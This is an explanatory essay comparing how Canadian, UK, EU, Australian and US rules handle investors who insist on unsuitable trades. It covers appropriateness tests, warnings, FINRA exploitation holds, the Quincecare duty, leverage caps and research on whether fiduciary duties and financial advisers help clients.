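The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, support customers in pursuing their financial objectives, and communicate in ways customers can understand. Firms don't have to guarantee good results or overrule an adult who understands a risk and accepts it, but the duty makes the quality of the warning more important. If a firm's insistent clients all sign the same paragraph and later turn out not to have understood it, the firm would find it hard to claim that it had supported their understanding.

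The duty also covers platforms that give no advice, so a UK platform must consider whether its screens push clients towards foreseeable harm, but it doesn't have to assess whether each order suits the client's finances.

Targeted support, introduced in April 2026, lets authorised firms suggest a product or course of action to a group of customers with similar characteristics, without fully assessing each person. A firm might suggest slower withdrawals to retired customers who are drawing down their savings too fast. In Canada, a self-directed platform can show a typical mix of investments for someone near retirement, but must make clear that it is not saying whether the mix suits that person.

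If the retired client received such a suggestion and ordered the tripling fund instead, she would probably not count as an insistent client, because the guidance refers to a personal recommendation. The firm would presumably treat her order as made without advice. It would have told her something useful, but not why this fund was wrong for her.

### The appropriateness test

A European firm that gives no advice must usually run the appropriateness test and warn the client if she fails it. Under the article of MiFID II that ESMA reproduces, if a client refuses to answer or leaves too much out, the firm must warn her that it can't tell whether the product is appropriate. The firm may use standard wording for either warning. The UK kept much the same test after leaving the EU.

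ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II appropriateness and execution-only requirements* (2022) describe how firms should test a client's knowledge and experience. Firms should ask questions with right and wrong answers, and let clients reply that they don't know, rather than ask them whether they understand a product, because people tend to overestimate their knowledge. For leveraged products, firms should find out whether clients understand the mechanism that makes the product risky, whether they have traded such products before, and for how long.

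Some arithmetic shows why the form of the questions matters. Suppose a test has four questions and a client passes with three correct answers. If each question offers *k* possible answers and she guesses all of them, her chance of passing is

4(1/*k*)³(1 − 1/*k*) + (1/*k*)⁴

She passes 31 percent of the time with true-or-false questions (*k* = 2), but only about 5 percent of the time with four options per question. Ten attempts at the four-option test, with fresh questions each time, give her a 41 percent chance of passing at least once. If the questions stay the same and the website shows her which answers she got wrong, she will pass much sooner. ESMA therefore suggests limiting retakes, varying the questions, or imposing a waiting period.

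A client who fails the appropriateness test can usually still buy the product. ESMA accepts that a firm may let her proceed after a warning, and the EU's detailed rules require the firm to record the warning, whether she asked to go ahead, and whether the firm agreed. So she has little reason to cheat on the test, except to avoid the warning.

Firms must leave a client's finances and goals out of the test, even if they know them. ESMA wants firms to avoid giving clients the impression that such information counts. A customer who believed that the bank had checked her finances might take its silence as approval, though the rule looks perverse when the bank can see that she is about to spend half her savings on a leveraged product. ESMA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2026) lists the authorities in Belgium, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic among those that comply with the guidelines.

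A firm that only carries out orders can skip the test for simple products. These include ordinary listed shares and bonds, money-market instruments, most standard European retail funds, and deposits whose risks are easy to understand. Shares and bonds that embed a derivative (a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an index) don't qualify. The client must initiate the trade, and the firm must tell her that there will be no test and comply with the rules on conflicts of interest. The exemption doesn't apply if the firm lends her money for the trade.

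The tripling fund would almost certainly need the test. European rules generally limit a standard retail fund's market exposure to about twice its assets, so a European client who wants to triple a daily move usually has to buy exchange-traded debt whose return depends on a derivative.

### Advice based on missing information

Australia requires a warning similar to the European one for clients who don't answer, but it applies to advice. Under section 961H of the Corporations Act, an adviser must warn the client if it is reasonably apparent that the advice is based on incomplete or inaccurate information about her. The adviser must tell her that the advice is or may be based on such information, and that she should consider whether it is appropriate for her before acting on it. The adviser must give the warning at the same time as the advice and by the same means.

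If the retired client refused to say whether she had other savings, an Australian adviser could still suggest a fund and attach this warning. But the adviser couldn't use the warning to avoid asking, because the safe-harbour steps include making reasonable inquiries to complete her information. The warning doesn't help much with a client who has told the adviser everything and wants the tripling fund anyway, because her information is complete and she disagrees with the conclusion.

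### The retired client in three places

In the table's example, a client wants $150,000 of a product that triples an index's daily move. In the Canadian case, she asks a full-service broker for it. In the UK case, she insists on it after an adviser recommends something else. In the EU case, she orders it from a firm that has given her no advice.

| | Canada | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the procedure | Her order | Her decision to depart from the advice | Her order for a complex product |
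| Whether her finances count | Yes | Yes, in the original advice | No |
| What the firm tells her | Why the trade is unsuitable, and what to do instead | Why it recommended something else, and the risks | A standard warning if she fails the test or doesn't answer |
| What she has to do | Confirm the order on record | Acknowledge that it goes against the advice | Ask to go ahead after any warning |
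| Whether she can buy | Yes, if the firm agrees | Yes, if the firm agrees | Yes, if the firm agrees |

The former derivatives trader from the earlier example can end up with the same investment in all three places, but what she hears beforehand would differ. The Canadian broker and the UK adviser would give her the full explanation, while the EU firm would give her no warning because she would pass its test.

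If she had used a self-directed platform in each place, she would have lost most of the Canadian protection, and she might have received more warning from a platform in Paris than from one in Toronto.

### Whether a warning informs the client or protects the firm

A recorded warning can help both the client and the adviser, but advisers often describe it as protection for themselves. Mondaq's article presents the Canadian steps as protection for advisers as well as clients. Investment Executive's *But that's what the client wanted* reminds advisers that they can refuse a trade, because a single complaint can threaten their licence and livelihood. An adviser worried mainly about complaints will want a warning that covers every possible risk, and such a warning is usually long and hard to read.

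The Canadian steps include offering a suitable alternative, which does little for the firm's defence but probably helps the client a lot. A client who is told only that her plan is bad still has $150,000 to invest and no other plan for it. If the broker also offers her a steadier fund, she can change her mind and still invest the money.

Firms don't usually publish how many insistent clients change their minds, so there is little direct evidence. An experiment on advertising gives some idea of which warnings work. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, showed people advertisements for a fund with high past returns. Some versions carried the SEC's required disclaimer that past performance doesn't guarantee future results, which affected neither people's willingness to invest nor the returns they expected. A blunter warning, that high past returns generally don't persist,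 worked much better.

The experiment's participants were responding to an advertisement, not defending a decision they had already made, so the result may not apply to insistent clients. But it suggests that how a warning is worded matters more than whether there is one. People skip sentences like "leveraged products carry a high degree of risk." The retired client might pay more attention if the firm told her that a similar fund once lost 53 percent while its index rose. If she spends $25,000 a year, the same fall would cost her more than three years of bills.

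Even good data on signed warnings would be easy to misread, because the clients who are asked to sign are those whom their adviser has already failed to persuade. Suppose 100 clients ask for an unsuitable trade, 60 drop it after a conversation with their adviser, and 2 of the remaining 40 drop it when they have to write an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement dissuades only 5 percent of the clients who have to write it, but the easier clients to dissuade have already dropped out. On a platform, where there is no conversation, only the standard warning can dissuade clients, and it is also easiest to dismiss there, with a click.

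Regulators don't always consider a warning enough, even a specific one. In 2018 ESMA required firms selling contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price movements, to tell retail clients what percentage of the firm's retail accounts lost money. National regulators had found figures of 74 to 89 percent. ESMA also limited the leverage on these contracts, so a client who wanted to bet despite the warning could no longer bet as much.

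## When a firm may delay or refuse an order

Warnings and confirmations leave the final decision with the client. A firm can sometimes delay an order even after the client has confirmed it, usually because the firm suspects that someone is stealing from or deceiving her. A poor choice of investment is rarely enough to justify a delay. Some products also have legal limits that retail clients cannot waive.

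### Suspected exploitation

FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* lets a broker temporarily hold a client's trade or withdrawal. The rule covers everyone aged 65 or over, including the retired client, who is 67. It also covers younger adults if the broker reasonably believes that a mental or physical impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

Her age alone does not justify a hold. The broker must also reasonably believe that someone has exploited her financially, is doing so, or has tried or will try to. Exploitation includes wrongfully taking her money or gaining control of it through deception, intimidation or undue influence.

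Suppose she orders $150,000 of the tripling fund because she read about it in a newspaper. The broker has no grounds for a hold, since she is buying an ordinary listed product in her own name and nobody else gains control of her money. Now suppose she instead asks the broker to wire the money to a "trading company" abroad, but she can't explain what the company does and a man in the background is telling her what to say. The broker could reasonably suspect exploitation, even if she insists that the transfer is her own idea.

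The first hold can last up to 15 business days. The broker must immediately start an internal review, and can add 10 business days if the review supports its suspicion. It can add another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state regulator, another competent agency or a court. The hold can therefore last up to 55 business days, or 11 weeks, unless an authority ends it early or extends it.

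Within two business days of starting the hold, the brokerage firm must explain it to everyone authorised to trade on the account and to the client's trusted contact, except anyone it can't reach or suspects of taking part in the suspected exploitation. Only someone in a supervisory, compliance or legal role can authorise a hold, and the firm must keep a record of its reasons.

When the rule took effect in 2018, it covered only withdrawals. FINRA extended it to trades in March 2022, and the law firm Cadwalader's *FINRA Amends Rule Protecting Seniors From Financial Exploitation* (2022) asked whether a broker would be liable for blocking a trade that would have been profitable. The rule doesn't settle this. It protects a broker from discipline under certain other FINRA rules, which is not the same as protection from a client's lawsuit. It also doesn't require a broker to hold a transaction.

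### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone the firm may call if it worries about a client's health, can't reach her, or suspects exploitation. FINRA's Rule 4512 requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to get the contact's name when a non-institutional client opens an account. The contact can't trade, withdraw money or overrule the client. If the retired client named her daughter, the broker could ask the daughter whether anything had changed recently, but the daughter couldn't cancel the order.

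According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), 42 percent of investors in a 2024 survey had named a trusted contact, up from 38 percent in 2021. Of those who hadn't, 81 percent didn't remember a firm asking them to, and 49 percent said they would be willing. If all the willing investors named someone, about two thirds of investors would have a trusted contact. People often don't do what they tell a survey they would do, but firms could clearly get more names by asking more often. FINRA also wants to let firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact" and let clients name one person for all their accounts at a firm.

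### A pause for customers of any age

FINRA (2026) asked the SEC on 13 August to approve these changes along with two larger ones. The first, a new Rule 2166, would let a broker delay any customer's trade or withdrawal for up to 10 business days if it reasonably believes there is fraud. The second would add three extensions of 30 business days to the existing holds for older and vulnerable clients, raising the maximum from 55 business days to 145, or 29 weeks.

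FINRA calls the shorter delay a "speed bump". The broker would use the time to talk to the customer alone and show her how the suspected scam works, because fraudsters try to keep their victims hurried and isolated. In January, FINRA had proposed a delay of five business days. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that firms and advocacy groups asked for a longer delay, partly so that brokers could investigate and arrange meetings in person.

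The longer extensions are meant for slow investigations. In a 2020 survey of brokers, about 53 percent of respondents had failed to resolve a withdrawal matter within 25 business days, then the maximum. FINRA estimates that about 28 percent of firms have had a matter take more than 50 business days. These figures count firms rather than cases, so they don't measure how common long investigations are. To use each new extension, a broker would have to follow up with the authority, have received no response, and still reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the client.

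Some brokers already delay suspicious transactions under their account agreements, occasionally for more than five business days, and the new rule would let them continue. The rule would mostly help brokers whose agreements don't cover such delays.

### Banks and the customer's own instructions

Banks have less freedom to pause a payment on their own initiative, at least in English law. Under the Quincecare duty, a bank must not carry out a payment instruction if it has reason to think the instruction is an attempt to misappropriate the customer's money. The law firm Hausfeld's *The Supreme Court determines the Quincecare duty’s capacity* traces the name to *Barclays Bank plc v Quincecare Ltd*, a case reported in 1992.

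In a typical case, a company's finance director orders the bank to send the company's money to his own account abroad. The bank's customer is the company, which never authorised him to take its money for himself. If the bank has good reason to suspect him, it should check with someone else at the company before paying.

The UK Supreme Court's *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023) addressed the harder question of what a bank owes a customer who gives the instruction herself because a criminal has deceived her. A fraudster posing as an FCA employee working with the National Crime Agency persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 to two accounts in the United Arab Emirates. A police officer had visited the Philipps at home and warned them of the fraud, according to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023), but Mrs Philipp still went into a Barclays branch and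 authorised payment.

A Barclays customer argued that the bank should have held back her payments while it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The Court of Appeal accepted that a bank could owe such a duty and thought the case should go to trial. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that when an account is in credit and the customer has authorised a payment, the bank must make it promptly, however unwise or risky the customer's decision may be.

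The court explained the Quincecare duty as an application of ordinary agency law. A dishonest finance director has no authority to defraud his company, so his instruction to the bank isn't the company's. Mrs Philipp gave her instruction herself, and Barclays had no reason to doubt that. The payment was still authorised even though her reasons for making it were false.

A bank can still have grounds to stop and ask questions if it suspects a signatory or doubts the customer's mental capacity, as Barrister Magazine's *Quincecare duty does not require banks to second-guess customers’ clear instructions* notes. The bank and customer can also agree on different terms in their contract. The judgment may leave room for a case in which the bank has reliable evidence of fraud that the customer lacks. But according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank, the Quincecare duty and APP fraud*,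 the size or destination of a payment doesn't count as such evidence, because the customer already knows both.

Mrs Philipp lost part of her case, but she could continue with a claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recall the money after she discovered the fraud, as Travers Smith's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* explains.

The decision is harsh on a victim of fraud, but if banks could be liable for every payment they should have suspected, they would stop many legitimate ones, and customers would have trouble paying a builder or buying a house on time. The better criticism is that the courts had to choose between a strict duty to pay and a vague duty to investigate, when a short delay with fixed limits might have worked better than either.

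The government later introduced such a delay through the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024. A UK bank can now hold a domestic sterling payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order, instead of the usual next business day. The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer led to the order. It must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it, and what it needs from her to make a decision. It must also cover any interest or charges she incurs because of the delay.

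Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud for domestic payments, up to £85,000 a claim. A bank that may have to pay for a missed fraud has more reason to look into suspicious payments, but it may also become too cautious. The sending and receiving firms split each refund equally, so a missed fraud could cost the sending bank up to £42,500, while an unnecessary delay might anger the customer and cost the bank a few pounds in interest. Neither measure would have covered Mrs Philipp's transfers to the Emirates.

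### Limits on the product

Regulators impose leverage caps and product bans when they decide that a product is too dangerous for retail clients in general. These limits apply even if the client understands the product perfectly and the firm has no suspicions about them.

The main example is the contract for difference, in which the client or the firm pays the other the change in an asset's price, without the client owning the asset. With leverage of *L* to 1, a price move of 1/*L* against the client wipes out her deposit. Some firms used to offer leverage of 500 to 1, so a client could lose her whole deposit on a move of 0.2 percent.

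In 2018 ESMA capped leverage at 30 to 1 for major currency pairs, 20 to 1 for major share indices, 5 to 1 for individual shares and 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies. Firms had to close a client's positions once her funds fell to half the required deposit, and she could no longer lose more than the money in her trading account. National regulators later made similar rules permanent.

ESMA cited findings that 74 to 89 percent of retail accounts lost money, with average losses per client of €1,600 to €29,000. The FCA had found that 82 percent of clients in a sample of UK accounts lost money. These rates include people who would have lost at lower leverage, so they don't show how much the caps help. The caps make losses slower and smaller but don't make unprofitable trades profitable, and many firms still report that more than two thirds of their retail accounts lose money.

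The limits also allow the retired client a much riskier trade than the tripling fund, which any competent adviser would warn her about. With $150,000 as a deposit, she could bet $3 million on a major index at 20 to 1. If the index fell 2.5 percent, she would lose $75,000 and the firm would close the position. The same $150,000 in the tripling fund would lose about $11,250.

A cap made less sense for binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a prediction comes true and nothing if it doesn't. A client who pays $100 for an even chance of receiving $180 loses $10 on average, so her expected loss after 50 such bets is $500. ESMA banned their sale to retail clients in 2018, and the FCA made its own ban permanent in 2019. In January 2021 the FCA banned the sale of cryptocurrency derivatives and exchange-traded notes to retail clients. It lifted the ban on exchange-traded notes in October 2025 but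 kept the derivatives ban.

These limits bind every retail client, but a client can sometimes avoid them by asking a firm to treat her as a professional. Under the EU rules, she generally has to meet two of three conditions: frequent large trades over the past year, a portfolio above €500,000, and at least a year's relevant work in finance. The firm must also assess her expertise. The former derivatives trader would meet the work condition but not the portfolio condition, so she would also need to meet the trading condition.

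### A foolish choice and someone else's choice

Outside these product limits, the rules mostly let a client make a foolish choice, but they allow a firm to delay her order when there are signs that the choice isn't her own. The retired client can place an unsolicited order for the tripling fund, or insist on it after a warning. But if a stranger is dictating her instructions, her order is poor evidence of what she wants, so a broker who delays it isn't obviously overruling her.

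Deception makes this distinction harder to apply. Mrs Philipp chose to send the money, but only because she believed a lie. The Supreme Court treated her authorisation as decisive. Under FINRA's rule and the UK's 2024 regulations, a firm may also consider how someone obtained the authorisation. That seems closer to respecting her wishes, since she presumably wanted to protect her savings. For the same reason, a pause is usually better than a refusal. Once the firm has told her about the suspected fraud and given her time to check, she can make a decision that is more fully her own.

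Some clients fall outside both descriptions. A compulsive gambler may know that he is ruining himself and be unable to stop, but nobody is deceiving him. A client with early dementia may order the tripling fund without understanding it, and there may be no exploiter in that case either. FINRA's hold would be hard to use for either client because it requires financial exploitation as well as age or impairment. The broker could call the trusted contact about the client with dementia and might be able to decline the order under its account agreement.

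### False alarms, age and losses from delay

Most suspicious transactions may turn out to be honest, because fraud is rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 withdrawals are fraudulent, and a firm's screening flags 90 percent of the fraudulent ones and 1 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 9 fraudulent withdrawals and about 100 honest ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged withdrawals are fraudulent. A flag alone would hardly support a reasonable belief that a withdrawal is fraudulent, so the broker needs to call the client and look at the details before freezing it.

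Even so, a short pause can be worthwhile when fraud is fairly unlikely. Let *p* be the chance of fraud, *S* the amount a pause would save, and *c* what it costs an honest client. The pause does more good than harm on average if

*pS* > (1 − *p*)*c*

With *p* at 8 percent and $150,000 at stake, the left side is $12,000. If waiting costs an honest client $200, the right side is $184. This is a good argument for quick calls and short delays. It is a weaker argument for holding money for months, because *c* can then be much larger and the firm has had time to find better evidence.

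The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, supports short delays but warned that long holds could lock older people out of their accounts, as InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026) reports. If the retired client spends $25,000 a year, she would need about $14,000 during a hold of 145 business days. FINRA's proposal would partly address this problem by allowing a firm to restrict a whole account only if it has a process for letting legitimate transactions through, such as regular bill payments, and does let them through.

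Delay is most dangerous when the client wants to sell something volatile. If the broker holds up her sale of $150,000 of the tripling fund and the index falls 5 percent the next day, she loses $22,500. The index might rise instead, but she had asked to get out. Since FINRA's rule covers trades and withdrawals separately, the broker could often carry out the sale and hold only the withdrawal. The cash would then be safe from both the market and the suspected thief. This wouldn't work if the trade were part of the fraud, as when someone has tricked her into buying worthless stock.

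The age threshold could be criticised as discriminatory. A sharp 66-year-old can face an 11-week hold on suspicion of exploitation, while a trusting 64-year-old with no impairment can't. Staff may also see an unusual withdrawal as adventurous in a man of 40 but confused in a woman of 80. FINRA defends the threshold on the grounds that older people on fixed incomes often can't replace what they lose, and that adult protective services exist to investigate their cases. Requiring a reasonable belief also limits unfair holds, provided that firms don't treat age itself as evidence. The proposed delay for all customers would reduce the difference in treatment, but an older client could still face a hold of 145 business days where a younger one faced 10.

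Telling other people about a hold creates a privacy problem. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, objected to mandatory calls to trusted contacts when a firm suspects fraud but sees no sign that the customer is vulnerable. For example, a 40-year-old who clicked on a malicious link might not want his mother to know. SIFMA wanted firms to decide when such a call would help.

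Regulators and investors' lawyers worry more about vague standards. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, supported the January proposals but asked for clear oversight of holds, detailed and timely notices, and guidance on what counts as a reasonable belief. FINRA concedes that some customers may feel that delays impose on their autonomy more than they protect them, and says it can't estimate the size of the indirect costs. Records of every hold would help settle the matter if firms also published how many of their suspicions proved correct, but the rule only requires firms to keep the records and show them to FINRA on request.

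## Whether stricter duties help clients, and whether clients heed advice

Much of the best evidence on stricter duties comes from annuities, insurance contracts that people buy to save for retirement or to provide an income. Brokers sell many of them, and commissions vary a lot between products. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, whose value depends on the funds inside the contract. Insurers typically paid brokers higher commissions on more expensive annuities, and sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

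On these estimates, an insurer with money to spare would win far more business by raising its commission than by cutting its charges. Competition between insurers could therefore make annuities worse for clients.

Sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 percent after the Labor Department proposed a fiduciary standard for brokers, which the Fifth Circuit struck down in 2018. Egan and colleagues attribute the drop partly to brokers paying more attention to expenses and partly to insurers offering relatively more low-cost contracts. The change in what insurers offered could help even clients whose brokers ignored the rule. According to their model, investors were better off overall.

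The proposal applied to the whole country at once, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes in the industry. InvestmentNews' *Morningstar* reports a similar result for mutual funds, where the rule reduced flows into funds with high sales charges. But Szapiro of the research firm Morningstar also credited the industry's move towards cheaper funds since the financial crisis and the number of professionals switching from brokerage to advisory work. Fund expenses had been falling for more than 20 years, so the rule probably sped up an existing trend.

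### Brokers on either side of a state border

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses a better comparison group. Courts in only some US states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty under common law. The paper compares individual annuity sales in neighbouring counties across state borders, where clients and local economies should be fairly similar. Registered investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty in every state, so their sales provide a further check. If clients on one side of a border simply preferred better annuities, these advisers' sales should also have differed across the border.

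The fiduciary duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year, and about 16 percent fewer affected firms entered the market. If the retired client's $150,000 would otherwise have earned 5 percent a year, the extra return would add about $5,900 over ten years. That gain is worthwhile but smaller than the $25,200 difference between the two funds in the earlier example.

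The duty could have raised returns in two ways. It might have made bad advice more expensive to give, for example because clients could sue over it. Or it might have raised every broker's fixed costs, so that some firms left and the remaining ones happened to give better advice. If only fixed costs mattered, an even stricter duty could drive out good firms along with bad ones. Bhattacharya and colleagues found evidence of both effects, and in their simulations advice kept improving as the duty became stricter. But clients who can no longer find a broker don't benefit from that improvement.

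The data came from annuity sales by one large financial company, so the effect might differ for share trading or for firms that sell other products. A duty that clients can enforce in court may also work better than one that exists mainly in disclosure documents. Boyson's *The worst of both worlds* examined firms registered as both brokers and advisers, and found that they didn't appear to treat fiduciary clients much differently from brokerage clients. The fiduciary clients faced the same conflicts, including pressure to buy insurance and the firm's own funds. They also appeared to pay higher fees than the brokerage clients, without obviously getting more financial planning.

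Boyson's comparison is weaker evidence about cause and effect, because clients choose their firms and account types. A client with complicated finances might pay more anywhere. It is still a bad sign that the same firm would sell the same funds under either duty. Firms that act only as advisers broke regulatory standards less often and charged their clients less, which suggests a firm's business model may matter as much as the legal duty it owes.

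### What researchers know about Reg BI

Most evidence on Reg BI covers what firms do, and very little measures what happens to clients' money. State securities regulators reviewed 443 brokerage firms after the rule took effect. According to InvestmentNews' *State regulators*, 65 percent of firms were not discussing cheaper or less risky products when recommending complex, costly or risky ones. The regulators' president concluded that most firms were operating as they had under the suitability rule. SIFMA replied that the report overlooked many substantial changes.

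A later review of the second and third years of Reg BI looked at four kinds of product, including the leveraged funds that attract the retired client. According to Carlton Fields' *NASAA Report on BD Compliance With Reg BI*, the regulators saw steady progress but thought firms still relied heavily on their old suitability policies, and they called firms' efforts on the new standard of care "perfunctory".

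The Insured Retirement Institute (2025), which represents companies that sell annuities, published a survey by Greenwald Research of nine leading companies with 60,000 financial professionals and 13 million investors. The survey recorded the policies and procedures these companies had introduced. Companies this large can afford more compliance staff than a typical small broker, so the results probably don't describe the whole industry. Greenwald Research's earlier *Analysis of NASAA Surveys on Reg BI* (2022) scrutinised the state regulators' work and appears on the website of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

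Neither side's surveys can show whether clients are better off, because salespeople can ignore a firm's excellent procedures and a firm with poor paperwork can still sell cheap index funds. A proper test would compare what similar clients bought and paid before and after June 2020, ideally alongside products the rule didn't cover.

Such a test would be difficult because Reg BI took effect early in the pandemic, when markets and trading habits were changing quickly. Fixed annuities are generally outside the rule, but they would be an imperfect comparison because many states were adopting a best-interest standard for annuities at about the same time.

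### Small savers who might lose their adviser

The main argument against stricter duties is that they could leave people with modest savings without any advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)* reports that SEC officials and business groups believe the broker's model especially appeals to less wealthy investors. An adviser who charges a percentage fee needs an account large enough to cover the cost of continuing service.

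If serving a client costs an adviser *C* dollars a year and the fee is a fraction *f* of the account, the smallest account worth taking is

*A* = *C* / *f*

If serving a client costs an adviser $1,500 and the adviser charges 1.5 percent of assets, the client needs at least $100,000 for the adviser to break even. If a new rule adds $300 of paperwork per client, that minimum rises to $120,000, and a client with $110,000 becomes unprofitable. The extra $300 hardly matters to an adviser whose clients have millions.

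Some evidence suggests that firms respond to stricter duties by limiting advice. Deloitte studied 21 financial institutions for SIFMA in 2017, as they prepared for the Labor Department's rule, and 53 percent reported limiting or ending brokerage advice for retirement accounts. The changes affected about 10.2 million accounts. SIFMA opposed the rule, so it had an interest in the result, but the number of accounts is too large to dismiss. Many of those clients could still have moved to a fee-based account or invested without advice, and the study couldn't show whether they were worse off.

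The United Kingdom banned most commissions on new investment advice from the start of 2013. If the argument is right, the ban should have caused a severe shortage of advice. A 2014 review for the FCA found little evidence that advice had become significantly less available, but two years later an official market review concluded that it was too expensive for many people with small amounts to invest. Those people had also paid for advice under the old system, through commissions they may not have noticed.

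Losing an adviser harms a client only if the client would do worse without one. Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, tested this using a change in Oregon's university retirement plan. For some years, new members could choose a provider that offered a broker's help, and less experienced investors were more likely to do so. After the plan removed this option, the kinds of people who would have chosen a broker turned to target-date funds, which hold a mix of investments and gradually reduce risk as retirement approaches.

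The broker clients' portfolios carried about as much risk as the target-date funds but earned significantly lower risk-adjusted returns, partly because broker fees averaged 0.9 percent a year. These clients would apparently have been better off without the advice. But they had a good alternative in the target-date funds, whereas a saver who lost her broker and had no retirement plan might leave her money in cash for twenty years.

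*Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) offers a reason why even expensive advice can help such a saver. In its model, people who trust an adviser feel less anxious about risk, so they invest in shares they would otherwise avoid. The client can gain even if the adviser has no skill at picking investments. Suppose shares return 5 percent a year, cash returns 2 percent, and the adviser's fund costs 1.5 percent. The client keeps about 3.5 percent, which is much less than she could earn in a cheap index fund but more than she would earn in cash.

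Officials and the fund industry also disagree about how much broker-sold funds cost clients. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found lower returns on "bundled" share classes, which pay the broker out of the fund's charges. It warned that buying funds through brokers could cost investors tens of thousands of dollars. The Investment Company Institute, the fund trade association, replies in *GAO Analysis Misrepresents Case for DOL Fiduciary Rule* that bundled and unbundled funds had statistically the same gross returns after adjusting for risk.

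If the trade association is right, brokers aren't steering clients towards badly managed funds. But gross returns leave out the funds' charges, which were the only difference between the two funds in the earlier example. Whether the client would have wasted money on the extra charges depends on what the broker's advice was worth.

### Advisers who go along with mistakes

Regulators usually attribute bad advice to conflicts of interest. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, argue that researchers have concentrated on these conflicts too, and that the advice clients receive also depends on the cost of providing it and on mistaken beliefs held by clients or advisers.

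Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, tested how advisers respond to clients' mistakes. They sent trained people posing as clients on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Some posed as return-chasers, who buy whatever has recently done well. Others claimed to hold too much of their employer's stock, a sensible mix of cheap index funds, or only cash. A good adviser should have corrected the return-chasers and suggested few changes to the index investors.

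Instead, the advisers tended to encourage return-chasing, which creates trades and fees. They often pushed actively managed funds, even when the visitor already had a diversified, low-cost portfolio, and recommended index funds in fewer than one visit in ten. They were more willing to object to employer stock, which was good advice but also suited the advisers, since selling the stock would free money for products they could sell.

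These were first meetings in one city, and an adviser might avoid criticising a stranger whose business he wants. Some advisers might have become more candid later. But a client decides at the first meeting whether to move her savings, so an adviser's politeness then can cost her money.

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, found that life-insurance agents in India mostly recommended policies that paid high commissions and were strictly worse for the customer than a cheaper alternative. The agents also went along with visitors' mistaken beliefs. When a new rule required them to disclose the commission on one type of product, they recommended it less and switched to other high-commission products that the rule did not cover. A disclosure rule that covers only some products may therefore just move clients from one bad product to another.

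### Advisers who believe their own advice

Foerster, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied how well Canadian advisers fitted portfolios to their clients. Client traits, including risk tolerance, age, time horizon and financial knowledge, explained only about 12 percent of the differences in how much clients held in risky assets. Adding the identity of the adviser raised this to about 30 percent. Similar clients could therefore easily receive different portfolios if they had different advisers, and an adviser might give much the same portfolio to quite different clients.

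This result counts against the suitability check, which assumes that information about the client affects the recommendation. Client traits might have mattered more if the researchers had measured them perfectly. But poor measurement doesn't easily explain why the adviser mattered so much, and the adviser's influence remained when the researchers compared the same client under different advisers. The adviser's own portfolio also strongly predicted what his clients held.

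The advised portfolios cost about 2.5 percent a year, which is 1.5 percentage points more than funds that adjust automatically with age. On the retired client's $300,000, the extra cost would be $4,500 a year, nearly a fifth of her spending if she spends $25,000 a year. She might reasonably expect more individual attention for that price.

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, looked at how more than 4,000 Canadian advisers invested their own money. Most invested much as their clients did, trading often, chasing returns and preferring expensive active funds. Both groups fell short of their benchmarks by about 3 percent a year after fees. The advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry, which suggests they weren't doing it just to persuade clients to buy the same investments.

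A duty of loyalty does little to change the advice of an adviser who sincerely thinks his expensive fund is the best. He has no bad motive to suppress, and disclosing his commission won't change his mind. A duty of care can help more, because it requires him to compare the fund with cheaper ones whatever he believes. In the J.P. Morgan case, the SEC didn't need to show that anyone had acted out of greed.

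Conflicts of interest are also hard to separate from mistaken beliefs. A firm that earns more from active funds has a reason to hire salespeople who favor them and to train the rest to do the same. Those salespeople can then honestly recommend the funds that earn their employer more, and a regulator who looked only for dishonesty would miss the conflict.

### What clients lose by trading for themselves

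Clients can avoid a bad adviser by investing on their own, but many then make expensive decisions. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) examined 66,465 households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The 20 percent of households that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9 percent. At those rates, $100,000 would have grown over six years to about $191,000 in the active accounts and $269,000 in the market.

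Before costs, households that traded a lot earned about as much as those that traded little, so their lower net returns came mostly from trading costs rather than poor choice of shares. Buying a share and later selling it cost about 4 percent, counting commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices. Many brokers now charge no commission, so that figure is a poor guide to current trading costs.

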